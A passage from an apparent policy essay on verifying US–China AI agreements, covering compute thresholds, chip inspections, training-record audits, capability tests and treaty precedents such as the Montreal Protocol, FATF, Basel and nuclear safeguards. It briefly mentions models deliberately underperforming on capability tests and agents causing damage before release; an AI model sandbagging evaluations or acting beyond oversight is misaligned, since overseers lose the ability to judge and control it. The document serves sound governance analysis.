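| Dialogue, September | On SI, with the next exchange by November | On AI, with the next round in November | Published by both |
| Incident channel, September | For SI incidents | For AI-related incidents | Published by both |
| Guardrails, November | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | Xinhua mentions only coordination on security risks | Trump's interview with NBC |
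| Military AI, November | Humans involved in major military action | Xinhua mentions only human control of AI in general | Bessent's interview with CNBC |

Xi may have accepted the last two points even though Xinhua did not mention them, since official summaries leave things out. But both countries' accounts included the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, so the broader military agreement of 2026 appears less well established. The leaders have another chance to put something in writing at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

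### How much to attempt

One view is that the two governments should start with technical practice and leave agreements for later. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued for this in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, published in July 2026 before the planned dialogue (MacCarthy, 2026). He wanted the dialogue to begin with information about risks and ways to assess and reduce them. For example, engineers could compare how they test whether a model helps with biological weapons without first settling the dispute over chips. The Geneva talks support this advice, because the grievances each side raised there were political and no test method could have resolved them.

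MacCarthy thinks the modest start should lead to a neutral technical body that would write standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Approved auditors would test every model against these standards before release. The United States could bar cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face from hosting foreign open models that had not passed, and China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. His argument is partly commercial. Without security guarantees, he expects both countries to move towards banning each other's models, and Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

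China is unlikely to accept certificates it had no part in designing, for the reasons Arthur Mensch gave about American standards. The plan also applies only to the release of models, so it would miss a dangerous model that a company or army used only internally.

Supporters of negotiated limits think sharing testing methods changes too little, because two governments can share every test they have and still race if neither agrees to restrict its own development. Those who want to halt the development of superintelligence, or to pause AI development above a computing threshold, therefore want the United States and China to negotiate limits on what their developers may build. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would support a simultaneous pause only on terms that everyone could verify, so this approach depends on whether such terms exist.

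Export controls complicate both approaches. They slow Chinese developers, which reduces the number of places that could build a frontier model. Bessent regards the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But a country that is behind has little reason to accept a limit that keeps it there, and the leader may see no need for one. The controls also affect verification. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it is allowed to buy, while it built its own chips. As Chinese factories supply more of the country's computing power, American sales records will reveal less about how much it has.

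### How reliable the checks must be

Verification can work without catching every breach, provided a country expects to do worse by cheating than by complying. The payoff table for a collaboration problem shows roughly how good verification must be. In that table, a country gets 3 points a year if both countries are careful and 2 if both race. Let T be the points it gets in a year when it races alone, and let d be the value today of a point next year. Suppose the other side discovers a breach with probability p each year and then races permanently.

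A year of cheating gains T − 3 points. It also brings a probability p of losing 1 point in every later year, and that stream of losses is worth d/(1 − d) today. Cheating does not pay if:

p ≥ (T − 3)(1 − d)/d

If a country values a point next year at 0.9 of a point today, the required chances are as follows.

| Yearly value of racing alone (T) | Chance of discovery needed each year |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11% |
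| 7 | 44% |
| 12 | 100% |

Even a poor system of checks is enough when the temptation to cheat is small, but no system is enough when it is very large. The formula also understates the risk of cheating for the largest prizes, because it assumes that the victim can still retaliate. If a secret project gave one country a decisive military lead within months, the other would start racing too late to punish it.

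### Ways of checking an AI agreement

Suppose the United States and China agree that developers must report every training run of more than 10^26 operations and hold the model back until it has passed certain tests. An operation here is one addition or multiplication. An H200 chip can do about 10^15 a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. A run of this size would then take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips working for 90 days. Including cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes.

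A large data centre is hard to hide, so the first step is for each country to declare its data centres and the number and type of chips in each. The other side compares the list with satellite images of buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and with the sales records of the few companies that make advanced chips. This comparison can expose a large undeclared site, but it does not show what the chips are doing. The declarations also show a rival where valuable targets are.

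The count would miss smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 had been as fast as an H200 and had worked together, they could have finished the run in three weeks. A register that covered only American and Chinese territory would also miss the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad.

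Inspectors can then visit the declared sites and check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the register. If a country has secretly moved 1% of a site's chips, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. At a site with 100,000 chips, the 1,000 missing chips would take almost eight years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Anyone who wanted to finish within a year would have to move far more, and inspectors could catch that with a smaller sample. However, visits reveal a site's layout, suppliers and security, and sampling cannot find chips that a country never declared.

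Counting chips cannot tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work such as answering customers' questions. Inspectors need records for that. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of it, which prevents later changes.
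3. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that their snapshots belong to a recorded run.
4. They repeat randomly chosen parts of the run to see whether the record is true.

Repeating a thousandth of a run of 10^26 operations would take 1,000 chips about three days, which is affordable. Protecting the developer's secrets is the difficulty, because the record contains its code, data and weights. The inspectors' computers would have to sit in a sealed facility that both governments trusted and report only whether the record was consistent. Different chips can also give slightly different results for the same calculation, so inspectors need to know how much results can differ when nobody has cheated.

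Some of this checking could be built into the chips. Nvidia has developed optional software that can show where its chips are. But in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. A government that suspects the other side's chips are used for spying is unlikely to accept their use for checking compliance. Monitoring devices that both sides design and attach to the chips might be more acceptable.

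Tests of a finished model can show whether it is dangerous, which counting chips cannot do. The AI safety institutes already run such tests with friendly governments and companies. If rivals tested each other's models, each side would learn how capable the other's best model is, and *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that this knowledge could make a close race more dangerous. The test questions are also sensitive, because a good test for biological weapons reveals which steps matter in making them. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so American testers can examine those models without Beijing's permission. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, which would end that access.

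People inside a project can report things that sensors miss, such as a secret site or a false record. If 500 people know about a breach and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.05%, the chance of at least one report falls to 22%. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, and the EU's AI Office has a confidential reporting tool. A Chinese engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. An agreement would have to give staff on both sides a legal right to speak to inspectors, and perhaps a right to settle abroad.

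| Method | What it can detect | What a rival learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip counts | Large hidden sites | Total computing power and its location | Satellites are ready; there is no international chip register |
| Inspections | False declarations at known sites | Layout, suppliers and security | Methods exist; no agreement gives access |
| Training records | Unreported runs on known chips | Code, data and weights, unless inspectors work in a sealed facility | Research stage |
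| Model tests | Dangerous capabilities in known models | How advanced the models are | In use between allies, with uneven results |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Whatever the informant knows | Some protection in the US and EU, little in China |

Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a technical review from the research organisation RAND, mainly argues that each verification method can catch some of what another misses. It describes six largely independent approaches: one uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine these to verify rules on large-scale AI, but some of the technology still has to be built and tested against people trying to defeat it. In December 2026 the two governments could count large buildings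 and exchange test methods, but they could not yet confirm to each other what a particular data centre had trained.

### A limit of 10^26 operations

The threshold in this example is realistic. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure for its reporting requirement. However, Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty with that threshold would not have required reports or tests for most of the models that one of the world's leading developers released that year.

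Anthropic adds that public estimates of its training computation have typically been too high. Chinese analysts who relied on those estimates would have expected reports that never came and might have accused the United States of cheating. An American government without access to the company's records could not have reassured them. Outside estimates are therefore too unreliable for enforcing a computing limit, even when neither side is hiding anything.

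Lowering the threshold helps for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that developers use computation about six times more efficiently each year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations today, assuming the chips stay the same.

| | Operations for the same capability | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
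| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 7.5 MW |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 1.2 MW |

The negotiators would have to divide the threshold by six every year to keep covering the same capability. Each cut would bring more developers under the rules and make a forbidden run easier to hide. After two years, the run would fit into part of an ordinary data centre, which would look like its neighbours in satellite images.

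The treaty would also need strict rules for counting computation. A developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, improve it with another 6 × 10^25 and report neither. SB 53 addresses this by adding later training to the original total. It is harder to decide how to count the computation an older model used to produce training data for the new one, or the computation a finished model uses to reason longer about each question.

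Computation still has some use as a measure despite these problems. Anthropic calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need computing power for experiments as well as for the final training run, so a limit on the total number of chips a developer controls would be harder to avoid than a limit on one run. It would also be much more restrictive, since developers use the same chips to serve customers.

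### Measuring capability instead

A capability threshold would apply to a dangerous model even if training it took little computation. The two governments would have to agree on which capabilities count, choose a test for each and set the score that triggers the duties. They would also need detailed rules for running the tests. For example, a model might complete 30 of 100 cyberattack tasks with one attempt at each and 45 with ten. If the threshold were 40, the number of attempts allowed would determine whether the treaty applied.

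The tests would have to run during training as well as afterwards, because OpenAI's agents showed that a model can do damage before anyone releases it. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, required new tests whenever a model's effective computation (computation adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. A treaty could use a similar rule, but inspectors would need to see enough of the developer's methods to make the adjustment. They would also have to make sure that the model was not deliberately doing badly on the tests, and that the developer had not trained it to.

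Access is the largest obstacle to testing models' capabilities. A satellite can photograph a data centre without the owner's cooperation, but nobody can test a model whose existence a government denies. Capability tests therefore work best together with a computing threshold. A low threshold, perhaps 10^25 operations, could determine which developers have to report and submit to tests, and the test results could determine which models face restrictions. Similarly, the EU's AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 operations pose systemic risks, but lets developers argue that theirs do not and lets the Commission add smaller models that do. Rival powers would need a body they both trusted to play the Commission's role, and no such body exists.

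### What can be agreed without much checking

Incident notices need the least verification, since even occasional warnings are useful and a country that receives none is no worse off, as long as it keeps monitoring for incidents itself. If a government conceals an incident that causes harm abroad, the victims will often notice and trust that government somewhat less. The greater danger is that nobody answers, as when China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the US had shot down a Chinese balloon. The AI channel needs named staff, a list of incidents and regular practice calls more than it needs inspectors.

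An exchange of testing methods needs hardly any checking either, since each side can try a method on its own models. The protocol on non-state groups also needs hardly any, since each government has its own reasons to keep powerful models from criminals.

Inspectors could do little to verify the military understanding, since the same drone can fly with or without human approval and its software can be changed in minutes. Yet neither government wants a program to start a war by mistake, so each has a reason to keep its word in peacetime. That reason would weaken in a war if waiting for human approval meant losing the aircraft. The narrower promise about major operations is more likely to survive than the one covering any military decision.

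Compulsory testing before release would also require both sides to trust the tests and know that the model a company submitted was the one it sold. Limits on training, especially a halt, would require nearly every method in the table, the cooperation of third countries that host chips, and a way to examine training records without revealing their contents. If the United States and China want that option within a few years, their engineers could start jointly testing a sealed inspection facility now, using an old model that neither side minds showing.

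## What other international agreements achieved, and which AI risks resemble them

Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties on other subjects, including some between rivals that distrusted each other as much as the United States and China do now. These treaties give some idea of what an AI agreement could achieve and which AI risks need one.

### How well treaties work on average

"International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", published by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2022, was the first systematic review of the evidence on treaties' effects. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured what a treaty had changed, Hoffman wrote in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail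 to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier, *Do International Treaties Work?*.

The studies measured very different things, from trade flows to child labour, so to compare them the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). If a study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 4%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, the Z-statistic is 2. With four times as much data and the same 4% cut, the standard error would fall to about 1 point and the Z-statistic would rise to 4. The method therefore shows the strength of the evidence for an effect better than it shows the effect's size.

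Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, though Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, acknowledge that researchers have studied many of them too little to tell. A few treaties seemed to do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour.

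Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, which is discouraging for AI because the G7 reporting framework and most summit promises rely on transparency. Trade and finance treaties did well with or without formal penalties, probably in part because a country that breaks a trade agreement can expect its partners to close their markets in return, even if the agreement sets no penalty.

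Treaties were also more effective when fewer countries negotiated them, and their effects were strongest around signing. Studies of ratification found much smaller effects, and studies of entry into force found none. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change what governments do, through public attention and contact between officials. If so, that supports the case for the AI summits. But governments may also sign treaties when they already plan to change their policies.

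### Objections to the average

Researchers tend to study treaties that produce a lot of data. Economists, for example, have written at least 71 papers on whether the World Trade Organization and its predecessor increase trade. A treaty that prevents a rare disaster gives researchers little to count, and if every country has joined a treaty, there are no non-members to compare with members. Most proposals for AI agreements aim to prevent rare disasters, so studies of this kind might find no effect even if an AI treaty worked.

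The countries that join a treaty also differ from those that stay out. According to Washington Monthly, the political scientist Yonatan Lupu estimated how inclined each state was to join human rights treaties and concluded that differences in this inclination probably explain why members look worse than non-members. Such differences could also make finance treaties look more effective than they are. In 2005, Jana von Stein argued that countries that accepted certain monetary duties under the International Monetary Fund (IMF) would mostly have behaved that way anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that a treaty can attract well-behaved countries and still restrain them afterwards, and that differences in which countries join explain little of the gap between von Stein's results and earlier ones.

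For *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, Hoffman's team announced its main comparisons in advance, which made it harder to pick out striking results afterwards but could not correct biases in the original studies. Such biases leave the finding on enforcement open to doubt, because governments may accept penalties mainly for rules they already intend to keep.

*How to evaluate a global environmental agreement* (Selin and Selin, 2026) compares seven environmental treaties and describes evaluation as a political process through which members learn and hold each other to account. On that view, reports without penalties can still be useful if members change the treaty in response. The ozone treaty is a good example, because its members tightened it several times.

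### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries started the process and every UN member later ratified the protocol. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) credits the protocol with preventing millions of cases of skin cancer, cataracts and other health problems.

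The Montreal Protocol bars members from trading in CFCs with countries outside it. The economist Scott Barrett and his co-authors think this is why it worked, because each new member makes it more expensive for others to stay out (Barrett (2024)). Suppose a country saves €3 billion by staying outside a treaty but loses €0.5 billion in trade for each member. It will stay out while there are fewer than six members and join once there are more than six. To ensure a large group from the start, negotiators had the protocol take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. *Earth stewardship* describes the ozone treaty as a case where the threat of trade restrictions helped turn a collaboration problem into a coordination problem.

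Richer countries also helped poorer ones pay for the change and gave them more time. Conditions were unusually favourable too. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that the danger was easy to explain, scientists agreed on its causes, CFCs had reasonable substitutes, and the benefits outweighed the costs for most countries. For some influential states, phasing out CFCs was worthwhile even if no other country did so.

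Scientists could also detect cheating from far away. In 2018, they used air samples to report that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty. Its members agree on standards, such as how banks should identify customers and report suspicious payments, and experts from other countries review whether each government applies them. FATF puts the countries with the most serious failings on a blacklist and less serious cases on a "grey list".

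Most of the punishment for being on a FATF list comes from banks in other countries, which check payments to and from the listed country more closely or refuse the business, because their own regulators could fine them for a mistake. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. By 2006, all 23 countries and territories that FATF had blacklisted in 2000 and 2001 had changed their rules enough to be removed from the list.

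FATF has clearly changed laws, which is more than the Seoul summit did by itself, but its effect on money laundering is much less certain and harder to measure. By FATF's count, the share of countries with satisfactory laws rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. A UN report estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system.

### The Basel bank rules

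Tom Wheeler's call for enforceable AI standards, published by Brookings, used FATF and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision as models. The central bank governors of ten large economies founded the Basel Committee in 1974, after a German bank failed and left foreign banks with losses. Wheeler mistakenly wrote that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis, which instead led to the committee's third set of rules, Basel III.

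The first Basel Accord, in 1988, required international banks to hold capital (money that can absorb losses) worth at least 8% of their assets, adjusted for risk. Banks with less capital can lend more cheaply, so no country wanted to raise its requirements alone. In 1987, the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard and suggested they might apply it to foreign banks in their markets, which gave Japan and other countries a strong reason to negotiate.

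The Basel banking rules have no legal force until a country adopts them. Its regulators can then penalise banks that break them. Average capital at large banks in the founding countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The rules did not prevent the 2008 crisis, and Roberta Romano argued that their treatment of mortgages may have contributed to it. Under Basel III, the best-quality capital at large international banks rose from about 7% in 2011 to nearly 13% by 2019.

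Countries still hesitate to move first. The Basel Committee finished Basel III in 2017, but in January 2025 Britain postponed applying the last of the rules until 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. Like banks, AI developers are private companies that compete across borders, save money by taking less care and mostly answer to regulators at home.

### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. Inspectors check records, install seals and cameras, and try to detect the loss of about 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb.

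These powers grew slowly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and argues that an AI agency could also start small. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had signed the NPT. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites in countries that accept it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the agency still works only with states' consent and cannot punish them itself. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response.

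President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that only North Korea has left the treaty, and that no country has succeeded in making nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty may not deserve all the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries that did not want these weapons had the least reason to stay out of the treaty, and American promises to defend allies reduced demand for them. Thirteen statistical studies have reached varying results, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether the data can ever settle the question. There is better support for the narrower claim that safeguards make a secret weapons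 programme harder and riskier.

### Weakest link, total effort and best effort

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* classifies global problems by how countries' efforts combine, which helps explain why some problems need nearly every country and others only one. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest participant, because the disease can spread again from the last country that has it. Limiting climate change depends on the sum of all efforts. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, because one successful mission protects everyone.

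Suppose three countries put in efforts of 90, 60 and 30 out of 100, and the weakest then raises its effort to 60. The table uses the average instead of the sum so that all results are on the same scale.

| What decides the result | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest participant | 30 | 60 |
| Sum of all efforts (as an average) | 60 | 70 |
| Single best effort | 90 | 90 |

Helping the weakest country doubles protection against the first kind of problem and does nothing for the last. Barrett has a separate category, mutual restraint, for cases in which countries have to refrain from something that might benefit them, such as using nuclear weapons. According to Barrett's table, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, enforcement is difficult in these cases, as it is for most problems that depend on the weakest participant or the sum of efforts.

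The next table applies these distinctions to five AI risks.

| Risk | What decides the result | Who must cooperate | Is national action enough? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of freely available models | Weakest participant | Every country with a developer able to publish a dangerous model; few now, probably more later | No | FATF |
| Loss of control at a leading developer | Weakest participant, and mutual restraint | The United States and China, and countries that host their developers' chips | Only if all such developers were in one country | Nuclear safeguards between rivals, Basel for supervision at home |
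| Cyberattacks | Mostly the sum of efforts | As many countries as possible | Partly | FATF |
| Bias in local decisions | Each country's own rules | Nobody | Yes | None needed |
| Military accidents | The less careful side, and mutual restraint | Countries whose forces may meet | Partly | The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea |

**Freely available models.** Suppose ten developers could publish a model that helps people make biological weapons, and each has a 5% chance of doing so this year. The chance that at least one does is 40%. With 20 such developers, it is 64%. After one release, anyone can download a copy, so more caution at the safest company achieves little.

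Governments can still control some of the other things an attacker needs. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that suppliers of made-to-order DNA can become safe havens in any country that leaves them unregulated. A body like FATF could set screening standards for these suppliers and list countries that ignore the standards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that the FATF model could also help countries align domestic checks on cloud customers without a formal treaty.

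**Loss of control.** Reducing this risk requires far fewer countries to cooperate, because only a few developers can build frontier models. The Basel accords show how home regulators could make competing companies keep a common safety margin. But the accords rely on regulators broadly trusting each other, so the United States and China would also need inspections more like the IAEA's.

AI Impacts classifies the technical work of making very advanced AI controllable as a best-effort problem, because one team's solution could help everyone. Governments can therefore pay for this research without waiting for a treaty. But *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety research also makes models more capable, so countries may want to keep it secret. For a solution to help everyone, careless developers would also have to use it.

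**Cyberattacks.** A country that secures its hospitals benefits immediately, even if its neighbours do nothing. Each country that arrests attackers also reduces the total number of attacks, unless the attackers move to another country, as money launderers do when FATF fails to stop them. Finding flaws in widely used software is again a best-effort task, because when Anthropic's model Mythos finds a flaw and the software's maker repairs it, every user who installs the update is safer.

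**Local bias.** *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* gives four reasons for countries to act together: harm across borders, companies moving to places with weaker rules, governments that lack the capacity to regulate, and the need for compatible rules. The last is the main one that applies to a biased hiring tool. Shared tests would also help governments that cannot develop their own, but applicants do not need a treaty to protect them, because the harm stays within each country.

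**Military accidents.** The four precedents offer little guidance on how to stop two armed forces from misreading each other. A better model is the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet governments, which gave their navies rules for keeping a safe distance, signals for announcing manoeuvres, and yearly meetings to discuss incidents, all without inspections. The US–China incident channel could work in a similar way for military AI.

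The table omits the Montreal Protocol because none of these risks combines total effort, easy detection and cheap substitutes. A trade ban like the Protocol's could still be useful, as in Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify countries.

Blomquist and colleagues note that nuclear, aviation and food safety rules often began in one country or region and spread later. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, the United States improved its reactor safety, and its experience later contributed to international standards. This supports starting with national rules on how developers contain dangerous tests. This pattern is less reassuring for weakest-link risks, because the accident that prompts the rules could itself be a global disaster.

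### Where the precedents stop fitting

AI changes faster than anything these agreements regulate. The worldwide CFC phase-out took 23 years, and the 1997 agreement on nuclear inspections came 40 years after the inspectors' agency was founded. Political support can also disappear in less time than that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites President Biden's 2023 reporting requirement for AI developers, which ended when the presidency changed hands.

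Speed also makes it harder to decide how much notice countries should give before leaving an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so Finke recommends letting members leave at four months' notice, and only in extraordinary circumstances. A longer period might trap members while an outsider overtook them. But Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so even four months' notice would use up more than half of it if the other side had already begun to race in secret. Finke also found that none of the earlier treaties set conditions for ending the agreement once it had served its purpose. For AI, Finke proposes a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would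 work out when development could safely continue.

Earlier agreements also covered private companies, including CFC makers and banks, so private development alone is not a major obstacle to regulating AI internationally. A greater obstacle is that AI companies often understand their models better than any official does. Bank regulators, by contrast, knew how to measure capital, and nuclear inspectors deal mostly with sites that governments own or license. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's observation that those best placed to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, while those with the most interest are the worst placed.

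Copying is a bigger problem. A country that wants plutonium has to run a reactor and process the fuel, and illegal CFCs leave traces in the air. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them in hours without leaving any such trace, so counting chips stops helping once a dangerous model exists and someone has copied it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists the ease of copying as one of the three main criticisms of a nuclear-style agency, along with the lack of agreement on AI's risks and doubts about whether the IAEA itself has succeeded.

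Finally, a country may gain far more by breaking an AI agreement than by breaking the Montreal Protocol, where cheating saved some money on refrigerants. Chatham House says political leaders reject calls to slow down because they see leadership in AI as so desirable and defeat as so dangerous. Finke argues that governments accepted nuclear inspections partly because they were convinced that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts the lack of international agreement about AI's dangers with the response to the bombing of Hiroshima. Trade penalties large enough to deter a chemical company or a small tax haven would probably not stop the United States or China from seeking a decisive military lead. They might stop a smaller country from hosting a developer that had left the United States or China to avoid the rules.
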